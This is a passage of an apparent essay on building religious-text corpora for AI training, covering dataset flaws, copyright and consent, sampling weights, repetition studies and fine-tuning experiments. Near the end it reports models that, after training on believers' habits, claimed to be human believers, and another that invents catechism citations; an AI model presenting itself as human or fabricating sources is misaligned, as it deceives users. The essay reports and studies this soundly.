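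The "Buddha Sutras" come from Thanissaro Bhikkhu's *The Four Noble Truths*, a modern study guide by an American monk in the Thai forest tradition. He selected the discourses, arranged them under headings and wrote an introduction. He translates *dukkha* as "stress", where most English books use "suffering", so a program that counts words will treat the same Pali term as two different words when it compares his translation with theirs. Sah and Fokoué list the text under Tibet, although the discourses come from the Pali canon of Theravada Buddhism.

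The dataset represents Christianity just as poorly. It uses four books, Proverbs, Ecclesiastes, Ecclesiasticus and Wisdom, in an old Catholic translation. None of them mentions Jesus, Proverbs and Ecclesiastes are also Jewish scripture, and Protestants generally leave the other two out of the Bible. The paper lists Christianity as a religion followed in "Central Asia/America". A follow-up study that added the Qur'an, *A Text Mining Discovery of Similarities and Dissimilarities Among Sacred Scriptures* (2021), gives the same phrase as the four books' place of origin, so a careless label became worse when the dataset was reused.

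Sah and Fokoué conclude that texts from neighboring regions resemble each other, and that the closeness of the Upanishads and the Tao Te Ching reflects the influence of India and China on each other. They measured the distance between two chapters x and y as

d(x, y) = √ Σ (xⱼ − yⱼ)²

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the number of times word j occurs in each. On raw counts, this measure depends heavily on length. Suppose two short fragments have 20 words each, with no repetitions and no word in common. Their distance is √40, or about 6.3. Now take two long chapters that are identical except that "Lord" occurs 30 times in one and 20 times in the other. Their distance is 10, so the measure makes the fragments with nothing in common look more alike.

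The Tao Te Ching has short chapters and the biblical chapters are mostly long, so length could explain much of the pattern. The paper also reports that cosine similarity, which corrects for length, could not separate the books. Influence between India and China is a poor explanation in any case, because the Tao Te Ching was written before Buddhism reached China.

In the paper's other test, software had to identify the book each fragment came from. The best method got 144 of 177 fragments right, or 81 percent, though it assigned all five chapters of Wisdom to Ecclesiasticus. Another method scored 34 percent, less than the 37 percent that answering "Yoga Sutras" every time would have scored. The best method's score may show only that translators have recognizable vocabularies.

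Teachers can reasonably use the set for exercises in classifying text. A curator could also use the text file as a list of leads to follow up in the original books. The set is not a sample of the religions it names, and it can't show what they have in common.

The same caution applies to larger comparisons. *Comparative Analysis of Religious Texts* (A D, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared themes in the Bible, the Qur'an and the Bhagavad Gita, and scores the emotional tone of verses with VADER, a tool designed for social media posts. Such scores depend partly on the translator's English.

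### Which scriptures researchers use, and why

For *Modeling the Sacred*, a study of how natural language processing researchers treat religious texts, Ben Hutchinson of Google Research searched the field's main archive for 17 names of scriptures. The counts were in the thousands for "bible", between 22 and 51 for "vedas", 21 or 22 for "talmud", 3 for "zhuangzi", and zero for "tao-te ching" and "daozang" (the Daoist canon). Even the lowest count for "bible" is about 270 times the count for "tripitaka", although there are fewer than five times as many Christians as Buddhists.

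These figures are rough. They are counts of papers that mention a particular word, so a search for "tao-te ching" would miss a paper that spells the title "Daodejing". When Hutchinson read the first 100 results for "koran", he discarded 36, ten of them because "koran" was a misspelling of "Korean". But the gap is too large for any plausible correction to remove.

He also sorted the relevant papers by purpose. Of 88 that used the Bible, 20 were about machine translation and 16 introduced a new dataset or similar resource. Five dealt with language modeling or pretraining, four analyzed the Bible as literature, and three helped people translate it. Of 64 papers on the Koran, 47 concerned machine translation, usually with verses as test sentences. He does not list moral teaching among the purposes. Researchers chose the Bible because it was free, carefully translated and already divided into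 verses, so the number of Bible datasets is not evidence that anyone has tried to make models more Christian.

Nearly half of the Bible papers dealt with Indigenous languages, for which there are few alternatives to the Bible. Even as language data, the Bible is limited, because it helps a lot with sentences like "Cain fought with Abel" but little with ideas specific to the speakers' culture.

Text from the web has a similar lean. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages, but their audit may understate the lean. They looked at only 20 documents in each language and did not speak most of the languages. Their instructions made notes about such text optional and set no threshold for "significant". In the cleaned version of the dataset, the median language has only 1.2 million tokens, not much more than one Bible.

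Cleaning can damage a religious corpus. Kudugunta and colleagues kept only pages with at least three lines of 200 or more characters, a common rule for excluding menus and junk. A page that prints the Dhammapada one short verse to a line would fail this test. For their translation data, they also tried lists of offensive words, but found that the lists for several languages contained "kafir" (unbeliever), "mercy" and "purity", all of which occur in the Qur'an. They judged the lists unusable in most cases. A curator should run scripture through separate filters and read the text those filters reject.

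### Copyright

Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build language technology, had been training translation models on JW300, a dataset taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, with about 100,000 sentences in each of some 300 languages. The case study *Masakhane* notes that anyone could download JW300 from OPUS, a well-known collection of parallel texts. In 2023 the network received legal advice that its use of the dataset infringed copyright.

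According to Teresa Hackett, of the nonprofit Electronic Information for Libraries, a Nairobi legal center called CIPIT found that the website's copyright notice expressly forbade text and data mining. CIPIT asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the Witnesses declined. Masakhane stopped using the dataset but kept the models it had already trained. Kathleen Siminyu, one of its researchers, said it was sad that the answer was "a blatant no" even after a demonstration of the good the work had done. CIPIT's *"AI for Good" Case 1* adds that Masakhane has since turned to data that communities create themselves.

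Hackett and CIPIT describe JW300 as biblical text, but according to Hutchinson most of it comes from the magazines *Awake!* and *Watchtower*. A curator who filed it under "Bible" would be training a model on one denomination's commentary, with its own teachings about blood transfusions and the last days.

The episode shows that a text can be free to download without being licensed for reuse. A translator normally gets a new copyright in the translation, however old the original is. In the United States, works published before 1931 are now in the public domain. Many other countries protect a translation until 70 years after the translator's death. A curator who uses only public-domain translations will therefore rely heavily on Victorian and Edwardian ones. James Legge's *Tao Te Ching* of 1891 is in the public domain, for example, but Legge worked without the much older manuscripts that archaeologists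 found at Mawangdui in 1973 and Guodian in 1993.

Whether training on a copyrighted translation needs permission depends on the country. Melissa Omino of CIPIT told Hackett that a researcher in the United States might reasonably rely on fair use, an exception that courts apply case by case, whereas Kenya's exception is narrower and Ghana has no comparable one. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books it had lawfully bought was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. European Union law generally allows companies to mine text they can lawfully read unless the owner has reserved the right. The Jehovah's Witnesses' notice seems intended to reserve it.

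Some license terms are hard to apply to training. Tanzil lets anyone copy its Arabic Qur'an as long as they don't change it, since Muslims take great care to preserve the exact wording. Training software often strips out vowel marks, and a trained model may later produce a verse with a word wrong. A chatbot that looks up the verse in Tanzil's file and copies it is much closer to the kind of copying the license allows.

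A license also covers only the rights that the person granting it has. The UCI dataset's license allows any use, including commercial use, with credit. But Thanissaro Bhikkhu's 1999 copyright notice, on a copy of the study guide, allows redistribution only if nobody charges fees "for its distribution or use". Unless he gave the dataset's makers wider permission, they could not grant it to others. A company that charges for its model should ask him for permission rather than rely on the UCI license.

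### Consent when copyright is no obstacle

Missionaries produced many of the free translations in small languages to win converts. Hutchinson discusses the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua's argument that Christian and Muslim missions to Indigenous peoples amounted to cultural genocide, because religion was part of everything from marriage to storytelling. Hutchinson finds this apt in some cases but perhaps too strong in others. Some communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted the missions' Christianity in their own way.

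The translations still reflect this history. Samuel Ajayi Crowther, who led the translation of the Bible into Yoruba in the nineteenth century, translated "devil" as Eshu, the name of a Yoruba deity who carries messages between gods and humans. A model that learned Yoruba mainly from Crowther's Bible would learn that Eshu is Satan, which followers of the traditional religion reject. The curator should label such a text as Christian and Yoruba-language and not count it toward Yoruba tradition. Another problem is that buying a translation from a missionary organization may fund more missionary work.

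The CARE principles for Indigenous data, which Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues set out in 2020, are a stricter standard. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. For a corpus of recorded Navajo stories, collective benefit would mean that Navajo people get something they want from the project, perhaps a teaching tool for schools. Authority to control means that they decide whether outsiders may use the recordings and on what terms. Responsibility means that the curator must maintain a relationship with them and show how the data is helping them. Ethics means that their rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including in uses nobody has thought of yet.

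Authority to control is the hardest of these to honor in AI training. A community that changes its mind can have its stories removed from the next release of a dataset, but not easily from a model already trained on them. The curator therefore has to get consent before training, and should tell the community plainly that withdrawing it later will have limited effect.

It is also often unclear who can consent. In its study of Masakhane's work, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the communities connected by language data have "distinct, often conflicting, interests". An elder, a tribal council and a young programmer who wants a speech recognizer may disagree. In the JW300 case, the Witnesses had the legal right to refuse, but the people who speak the languages had no say.

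Large religions have the same difficulty. SuttaCentral has dedicated its own translations of early Buddhist texts to the public domain, which lets anyone train on them, but its website also hosted the call to keep it free of AI forever. BDRC hopes that companies will train on its texts. A curator can't get consent from Buddhists as a whole, but can ask the people who did the work for permission and respect a refusal even when the law would not require it.

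### Texts for initiates

Some traditions limit who may see or hear a text. In 1976 a group of Pitjantjatjara men went to court in Australia's Northern Territory to stop the sale of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. Elders had shown him sacred sites and told him religious secrets in 1940, and the book revealed them to women, children and uninitiated men. The court granted an injunction under the law of confidence, since the men did not own the copyright. A corpus builder who checked only the copyright page would have missed this restriction.

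Tibetan Buddhists traditionally reserve many tantric texts for people who have received initiation and instruction from a qualified teacher. 84000 publishes translations of tantras with a notice about these restrictions, and leaves readers to decide whether they should continue. A model in training makes no such decision and learns to predict the notice like any other text. BDRC did not explain in the announcement of its public-domain corpus how it will treat such works. A curator could ask both organizations for a list of restricted texts and exclude those texts.

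Excluding a text from a curated corpus makes some difference even if the text is already on the web. Exclusion would not make the text secret again, but a curated corpus repeats its texts many times and presents them as approved.

But some restrictions deserve more respect than others. Classical Hindu law reserved study of the Vedas, including the Upanishads, for initiated men of the upper castes. Hindu reformers have spent two centuries opening these texts to everyone, and a curator who restored the restriction would be siding against them. It makes sense to defer to a restriction that a small community uses to protect itself from outsiders, but a rule that mainly keeps a tradition's own women or lower castes from reading its scripture has a much weaker claim to deference.

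### A provenance record

A provenance record keeps these facts with the text so the next user does not have to find them again. The record below is for Paramananda's Upanishads. The printed edition, Paramananda (1919), lists him as the copyright holder, and the digital history comes from Project Gutenberg. The entries on review and use follow the specimen selection policy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
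| Tradition | Advaita Vedanta, as taught by the Ramakrishna Order; broader label, Hinduism |
| Contents | The Isa, Katha and Kena Upanishads, with an introduction and commentary |
| Not included | All other Upanishads, among them the Chandogya and Brihadaranyaka, the sources of the two "great sayings" that the introduction uses to sum up the whole literature |
| Original | Sanskrit; the book does not name the edition |
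| Translator | Swami Paramananda (1884–1940), who also wrote the commentary |
| Intended readers | Westerners new to the texts; the preface explains that he tried to remove whatever might seem obscure to "the modern mind" |
| Publication | Classes in Boston, then *The Message of the East*, 1913–14; revised as a book, 1919 |
| Digital copy | Project Gutenberg eBook 3283, produced by J. C. Byers; released June 1, 2002, updated March 30, 2014 |
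| Copyright | Public domain in the United States; expired at the end of 2010 where protection lasts 70 years after death |
| Known problems | The UCI set mixes verses with commentary and labels both "Upanishads" |
| Restrictions | Classical law limited Vedic study to initiated upper-caste men; Paramananda published for everyone |
| Review | Not yet done; needs two readers from different institutions, one of them from a school that rejects the Advaita reading |
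| Use | Hold until review. Then keep each verse with its comment in one document, introducing the comment with "Paramananda explains" |

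## How much weight each tradition gets

After clearing a set of texts for use, a curator still has to decide how often to train the model on each one. Training once on every text is also a decision, though the curator may not notice making it, and it weights each tradition by how much of its text happened to be available. Sefaria's Jewish library runs to hundreds of millions of words, while for the Akan of Ghana a curator might have one scholar's book on drumming. Few people would defend that ratio as a view of how much weight the two traditions deserve.

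### A formula for the shares

Researchers who train models on many languages have the same difficulty, since there is far more English text than Swahili. They usually deal with it by a formula that works equally well for traditions. If tradition i has n_i tokens, its share of the training is

p_i = n_i^a / Σ n_j^a

where the sum runs over all the traditions and the curator chooses the exponent a. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which applies the formula to recordings of Chinese dialects, describes the two extremes. At a = 1, shares are proportional to size and the largest source dominates. At a = 0, all shares are equal, and the model repeats the smallest source so often that it may overfit, which means that it learns those particular passages too closely and gets worse at predicting other text of the same kind. With a budget of T training tokens, the model reads tradition i's texts p_i × T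 / n_i times.

Suppose three traditions have 100 million, 10 million and 1 million tokens, and the budget is 111 million, just enough to read everything once.

| Exponent a | Shares (largest, middle, smallest) | Epochs (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1%, 9.0%, 0.9% | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 70.6%, 22.3%, 7.1% | 0.8, 2.5, 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 57.1%, 28.6%, 14.3% | 0.6, 3.2, 15.9 |
| 0 | 33.3% each | 0.4, 3.7, 37 |

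Giving the smallest tradition more weight means training on less of the largest one. Training leaves out about a fifth of the largest corpus at a = 0.5 and nearly two thirds at a = 0.

An exponent of 0.3 is common in multilingual work. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses it, which gives English 19.4 percent of the training in a mixture of 12 languages and 5.7 percent in a mixture of 200. Researchers sometimes choose the share they want first and then set the exponent to produce it. In *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of Southeast Asian languages, proportional shares would have given English 94.3 percent. The researchers set the exponent at about 0.83 so that English would get 89.7 percent, the same as in Meta's Llama 2. A curator can do the same, and should then publish the intended shares along with the exponent.

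Corpus builders must also choose a unit for measuring the size of texts. *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) measures each language in bytes, while *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) counts words. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a character of Tibetan or Devanagari takes three, so the same Sanskrit verse takes more bytes in Devanagari than in Roman letters.

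A scheme called UniMax avoids the exponent by capping the number of epochs and dividing whatever remains equally. With a cap of five, the smallest tradition in the example gets 5 million tokens (4.5 percent), the middle one 50 million (45.0 percent) and the largest the remaining 56 million (50.5 percent). *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports trying both UniMax and the formula on a small multilingual model. Both made the model better at the smaller languages but noticeably worse at the larger ones. Its developers cared more about the larger languages, so they used neither method.

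### How often a model can reread a text

For several years the usual advice was to train for no more than about four epochs. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) traces this limit to studies from 2022 and 2023 and notes that Microsoft's Phi-4 later benefited from as many as 12 epochs on synthetic text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the limit on repeating text by calculating how much fresh text would have improved a model as much as the repeated text did. A second epoch was worth nearly as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in shorter training runs and about ten in the longest. Larger models reached their limit sooner. On the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion after about four. Chai and Xiong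 tested only models that are small by current standards and trained them without some common safeguards against overfitting.

These runs repeated the whole training set, whereas a cross-tradition corpus would normally be mixed with a lot of other text. Mixing seems to help. In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found that a scarce source could usefully be repeated 15 to 20 times if the rest of the mixture stayed fresh. But Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, also used mixtures and got their best results with about five passes for mathematics and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. In their runs, one pass through the scarce text took up 2.5 to 10 percent of the training budget, so five passes took up between an eighth and a half. That may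 explain the lower limit, though neither team tested this.

Curators most need to know whether a small corpus tolerates fewer readings than a large one, but researchers also disagree about this. The theory in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) implies that it does. Li and colleagues found that size made almost no difference, while in some of Sedova and colleagues' mixtures the smallest sources did best with around 30 readings.

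The most relevant test used a corpus of musical notation cut down to 30 million and 3 million tokens. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing in such small sets from the start of long pretraining runs could do more harm than good. Adding the 30-million-token set late worked better. It made up 1 percent of the final 20 billion tokens, or about seven epochs. The same recipe repeated the 3-million-token set for about 67 epochs, and the model overfitted badly.

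The safe number of epochs is harder to judge when a model is fine-tuned on a small corpus alone. Baek and colleagues saw overfitting after roughly five epochs, but *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports none until after 64. A curator has to find the limit for the actual corpus by holding some chapters out of training and stopping when the model's predictions of them get worse.

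How a developer arranges the repetitions also matters. Chai and Xiong found that training on each portion of the data several times in a row did far more damage than repeating the whole dataset from start to finish. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated text at a tenth of the training and varied only the number of repetitions. The worst combination was a moderately large set repeated a moderate number of times, which wasted about a third of the computing power in the largest model tested.

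None of these experiments used scripture. On this evidence, the 7.8 epochs that the smallest tradition gets at a = 0.5 are probably safe in a mixture with plenty of other text, and the 37 epochs at a = 0 are probably too many. The real count for the Bible and the Qur'an may be higher than the formula gives, because the web already contains many copies of both.

*Merlin* (2026) summarizes earlier findings on how repeating a text raises the risk that a model will recite it word for word. Memorization rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and a slightly altered copy counts for about 0.8 of an exact one. English Bibles that revise one another may therefore count partly as repetitions. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that larger models memorize a text after seeing it fewer times.

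Memorization is sometimes useful with this kind of corpus. A Muslim who asks for a verse wants the exact words, but a living translator may object if the model recites her commentary. *Apertus* (2025) prevented an open model from reciting repeated book passages by using Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model is never trained to predict every token in the passage. A developer could apply it to the commentary but not to the verse.

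The best way to improve a small corpus is often to add more text. Sedova and colleagues compared training repeatedly on the top-rated 1 percent of a web collection with training on a much larger set of pages rated slightly lower. The larger set gave a lower loss by the end of training, 2.33 against 2.80. For a small tradition, this suggests that adding sermons, letters and legal rulings would help more than repeating the scripture a thirtieth time.

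### A very small part of the whole

The 111 million tokens in the example would be 0.00074 percent of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. At that scale the exponent hardly matters, because equal shares would raise the smallest tradition from 1 million tokens to 37 million, still less than 0.0003 percent of the run.

When the curator adds the text therefore matters more than its share of the corpus. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed how models behaved by making synthetic documents about AI systems roughly 1 percent of the training data. They got most of the effect by adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, which helps when a corpus is too small to fill 1 percent of a whole pretraining run. In a separate late stage of 20 billion tokens, the curator could reach 1 percent in fewer than two passes through the text.

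Giving a tradition a large share of the corpus does not guarantee that it will influence the model. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples. When the examples fitted both the charter and plain profit-seeking, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the team changed 164 of the examples to favor profit, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time, even though the charter documents contained more than two thousand times as many tokens as those 164 examples. Fine-tuning examples show the model what to do in its actual task, which a scripture corpus would rarely do.

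### Weighting by adherents

A curator could ignore the amount of text and weight each tradition by its number of followers. The table uses the estimates for 2020 in *Modeling the Sacred*, which lists six religions.

| Religion | Adherents (millions) | Share by adherents | Share by square root of adherents | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 2,383 | 37.9% | 28.6% | 16.7% |
| Islam | 1,907 | 30.4% | 25.6% | 16.7% |
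| Hinduism | 1,161 | 18.5% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Buddhism | 507 | 8.1% | 13.2% | 16.7% |
| Traditional Chinese religion | 310 | 4.9% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| Judaism | 15 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 16.7% |

Judaism makes up 0.2 percent of the 111 million tokens, or about 259,000. That is roughly a third of the length of the Hebrew Bible in English, and too little to fit the Talmud.

The counts are also uncertain. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* puts the number of Buddhists at 324 million, and changing only that figure would lower their share from 8.1 to 5.3 percent. Pew has no category for traditional Chinese religion. Its "other religions" category, which includes Daoists, Sikhs and Jains, covers 2.2 percent of the world's population, or about 175 million people, so it can't include all 310 million followers of traditional Chinese religion in the table.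 Most of them are presumably among the 1.3 billion people in China whom Pew counts as religiously unaffiliated.

Pew counts 24.2 percent of the world's population as religiously unaffiliated. A curator who weights traditions by number of adherents would have to give this group nearly a quarter of the corpus, and then decide which books represent people as different as a retired engineer in Shanghai and a lapsed Catholic in Montevideo.

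### What splitting a tradition does

If every tradition gets an equal share, the size of that share depends on how many traditions the curator counts, and scholars of religion disagree on what counts as one tradition. With six religions, Christianity gets 16.7 percent. If the curator lists Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant Christianity separately, there are eight traditions, and each of the other five religions falls to 12.5 percent. The three Christian traditions together get 37.5 percent, almost exactly what they would get if the curator weighted traditions by number of adherents.

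In the formula, dividing a corpus into k equal parts multiplies its total n^a by k^(1−a). This changes nothing at a = 1, but at a = 0.5 dividing a corpus into three multiplies that total by about 1.7. In the earlier example, this would raise the largest tradition's share from 70.6 to 80.6 percent and lower the smallest's from 7.1 to 4.7 percent. Weighting by adherents isn't affected, because the three groups of Christians add up to the same total.

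The specimen selection policy has this problem because it files texts under specific communities such as "Shafi'i jurisprudence". A curator can limit the effect by setting shares for the broader labels first, then dividing each share among the communities within it. Splitting Christianity into more communities would then not change Islam's share. But the broad labels come from the European list of world religions that Masuzawa criticized, and each community's share would depend on them. Publishing the shares at both levels would at least let readers see that dependence.

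### What each scheme claims

Weighting by size counts every page equally. It favors traditions whose members wrote a lot and whose institutions could pay for scanning. It makes the most sense for a corpus meant to record what people have written.

Weighting by adherents counts every living person equally. That suits a model that should represent its users fairly, although the curator should then count the model's users rather than the world's population. The number of adherents is a poor guide to how wise a tradition's teachings are. Buddhist advice about anger did not get worse between 2010 and 2020, even though the number of Buddhists fell by 19 million, according to Pew Research Center.

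Giving each community an equal share of the corpus assumes that each is equally likely to have learned something about how to live, whatever its size. This seems more reasonable than weighting by population for a corpus meant to improve a model's behavior, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever draws up the list of communities.

Square-root weighting is mostly a compromise, though it has some support in voting theory. In 1946 Lionel Penrose argued that if each nation casts a single block of votes in an assembly, the size of the block should be proportional to the square root of the nation's population, so that every citizen has about the same chance of affecting the outcome. His argument depends on how majorities form, so it doesn't directly justify the same weighting in model training, which involves no voting.

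None of these suits a corpus meant only to teach a model about traditions. In that case, each tradition's share should depend on how much the model hasn't yet learned about it. In a translation experiment by Baek and colleagues, adding specialized text during pretraining helped more when the general text contained less Japanese. The improvement rose from about 2 percent to 5 percent as Japanese fell from a tenth of the general text to a thousandth. This supports giving the Tibetan canon far more weight than the Bible.

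### Averaging text and averaging judgments

Altman's "weighted average" of humanity's moral view sounds like an average of judgments, but sampling weights average text. Suppose a model trains on several traditions and predicts as well as possible. The probability it gives to the next token x after a context c is

q(x | c) = Σ p_i f_i(c) f_i(x | c) / Σ p_j f_j(c)

Here p_i is tradition i's share, f_i(c) is the probability of context c in that tradition's texts, and f_i(x | c) is the probability that token x follows c in those texts.

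The three traditions in the example might disagree about whether one may lie to a killer about where his victim is hiding. If the largest permits the lie, the other two forbid it, and the question is equally likely to occur in all three, then at a = 0.5 the model gives "yes" a probability of 70.6 percent and "no" 29.4 percent. It does not produce a middle position, such as that the lie is somewhat wrong. If the developer has it always choose the most likely answer, it will answer "yes" every time, and the other two traditions will have no effect on the answer.

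The wording of a question can outweigh each tradition's share of the training data. If the question opens with words that are a thousand times more likely in the smallest tradition's texts than in the others, that tradition's weight in the answer rises from 7.1 to 98.7 percent. The shares therefore matter most when a user doesn't mention a tradition.

A tradition's share of the corpus can also differ greatly from its share of the text on a given subject. If Jewish texts are 10 percent of the corpus and a fifth of them are about food, while 1 percent of everything else is, then about 69 percent of the text about food is Jewish. A page also does not always support the view it describes. Aquinas begins each article of his *Summa Theologiae* with arguments for a position he is about to reject, and the model trains on those arguments too.

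The formula only partly predicts how real models behave. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a strong correlation (0.88) between the stances in training data and the stances models expressed on eight policy issues. But *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that how often a news source appeared in training text beside the phrase "journalistic standards" did not explain how highly models ranked it. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) found that all 20 models it tested favored some religions over others when users asked about conversion. Models differed in how they treated the same religion, which suggests that later training had changed what they had learned from the original mixture.

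A developer who wants to average people's judgments has to collect them, for example by asking several hundred people from each tradition what to tell a killer who comes to the door looking for his victim. The developer would still have to decide how to weight the answers, but each would represent a person's considered view rather than the number of pages someone wrote. The result could then be used in fine-tuning or in a constitution.

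## What training on these texts does to a model

How a curator weights the texts matters only if training on them changes how a model behaves. A few people have tried such training, mostly with small models, but their results are hard to interpret because religious texts differ from ordinary ones in so many ways. A Victorian translation of the Upanishads contains moral teaching, but also long sentences, a solemn tone and many archaic words such as "thou" and "verily". The extra training may also disrupt what the model learned earlier. If the model's answers to moral questions change after training, any of these could be the cause.

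Researchers can test whether a corpus's moral teaching changes a model by training a second copy of the model on a control corpus, which has the same length and style but lacks the teaching. If both corpora change the model in the same way, the teaching probably wasn't responsible. Few experiments so far have used a control corpus.

### One religion at a time

The most direct test is *Six Llamas*, which W. Russell Neuman and colleagues published in April 2026. They used LoRA to train five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each on the texts of one religion. They kept an untouched copy as a control and gave all six models the same 17 ethical prompts. According to the group's project page, *Recent Work*, the training text was 100 million tokens long. That is about a hundred times the length of the Bible, so the collections must go well beyond the best-known scriptures.

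In the group's earlier studies, six leading models all gave priority to care and fairness, and less weight to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Religious texts devote a lot of space to those last three values, so a shift toward them is one possible effect to look for in a model trained on such texts. The shift would not clearly be an improvement, since a model that defers more to parents may also defer more to a boss who wants something hidden.

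The design can't show whether such a change comes from moral content or from archaic style, because the untouched Llama had no further training of any kind. The change could also come from fine-tuning itself. *Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so a Llama trained on gardening manuals might also answer moral questions differently.

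Comparing the five religious versions to each other is more informative, because all of them had extra training. If one version objected to killing animals and the other four did not, extra training alone could hardly explain the difference. But the translations may still differ in style, as the King James Bible does from a modern American translation of a Buddhist discourse.

Seventeen prompts is also a very small sample. If a model gives a certain answer on about half of them, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 24 percentage points, so only a very large difference between two versions would be distinguishable from chance. The prompts are questions about a model's views on ethical issues, and its answers may be a poor guide to what it would do while carrying out a task.

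Some of the same researchers studied the original model's internal activity in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They used an AI-driven interpretability platform and 54 moral prompts. These included 17 dilemmas, policy questions and questions about the nature of ethics, as well as versions of the trolley problem that changed the switching mechanism or the identity of the people involved. Repeating the study on the five religious versions could help separate style from content. For example, it might show whether a question about euthanasia activates parts of the model that respond to old-fashioned English or parts that respond to the idea that life is sacred.

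### Style is easy to learn

The model *scholastic llm sft v2* shows how a model can pick up the form of religious writing without the substance. Its developer fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model, on the Catholic catechism, Aquinas's *Summa* and two books by Augustine. According to its documentation, the model hallucinates citations, confidently giving catechism paragraph numbers that look just like real ones. The documentation also dates the catechism to 1992. If the developer used that edition, the training data included the definition of lying that the Church revised in 1997.

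The format of the text may matter as well. *Building Domain-Specific LLMs Faithful To The Islamic Worldview* (2023) compares how well GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, answered questions about Islam after fine-tuning on three different datasets. The model trained on 10,000 hadiths scored 0.386 out of 1, while the one trained on only 400 questions with answers scored 0.403. Training on both sets gave 0.402, so adding the hadiths to the questions did not improve the score.

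The differences are small, and answering questions about Islam is not the same as behaving well. But the result makes sense, because a hadith reports what Muhammad said or did and doesn't show a chatbot how to answer a question. The fictional charter for trading ships had a similar weakness, since a few examples of the task could largely override it.

### A devout person's habits

Scripture also contains little about believers' everyday routines. In *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters*, a developer who publishes as AtakanTekparmak used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model on these routines. Each training set has about 90 first-person statements about diet, dress, prayer times, money and conduct, none of which names a religion or states a value. In the Jewish set, for example, the speaker might mention keeping separate dishes for meat and milk.

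The method comes from an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained a model on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's life and found that it took on his persona. AtakanTekparmak tested whether the same method could work with good values. The study used Qwen3.5-4B and one training set for each of six traditions: Roman Catholic, Orthodox Jewish, Sunni, lay Buddhist with a Theravada leaning, Hindu with a Vaishnava leaning, and observant Khalsa Sikh. A seventh set combined all six, and two controls used secular habits and scrambled statements, respectively. AtakanTekparmak trained three models on each set, changing only the random seed, the number that controls randomness in training.

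Training on the Jewish set raised the model's score on the common-sense part of ETHICS by 0.050, and training on the Islamic set raised it by 0.042. AtakanTekparmak says these gains are not robustly significant with three seeds. They were also picked out from results for several traditions, and the best of several noisy results will usually look good. Even a solid gain would show only that the model agrees more with the English-speaking crowd workers who labeled the scenarios, so an Orthodox Jew who disagreed with those workers would score lower.

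The more striking result is that six of seven tuned versions stopped describing themselves as AI. When AtakanTekparmak asked open questions about their view of the world, without naming a religion, they answered as a particular human believer. So the model did infer what kind of person has these habits, but it also took on that person's identity. A chatbot that tells a user it fasted yesterday is lying. Writing the training statements in the third person might avoid this, though it might also weaken the effect on values. The published summary doesn't report whether the versions trained on secular habits also claimed to be human, so it's unclear whether the religious content produced the persona.

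### An invented faith

Another approach is to give a model a creed of its own. Zhang did this with an invented religion, the faith of the Borrowed Spark, whose Saint Lumina hands down twelve commandments. These cover ordinary AI safety rules, such as not helping with fraud or weapons. Zhang wanted to know whether a model holds to such rules more firmly when they are part of its identity.

Zhang made four training sets of 130 examples each. Every set paired the same 100 dangerous requests with refusals, and the remaining examples were mostly harmless questions with helpful answers. One set had refusals written from plain rules, and another had refusals written from the creed. A third added examples in which the model describes its nature and reaffirms its commitments. The fourth kept the creed's general tone and safety commitments but dropped the religion and every claim about what the model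 is.

The difference is clearest in one of the training questions, from a user with heart problems who asks how many energy drinks to have in a day. The creed version of the answer declines to suggest a number "in good conscience" and cites its commitments. The version without identity claims is shorter and describes the medical danger.

Zhang then used LoRA to train three small models on each set and tested them on HarmBench, a collection of 320 requests that a safe model should refuse. Two other AI models judged the answers, and Zhang reviewed those they disagreed on without knowing which model had produced each one. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version refused.

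| Training set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 59.4 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| Plain rules | 64.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
| Creed | 67.8 | 62.8 | 57.5 | 62.7 |
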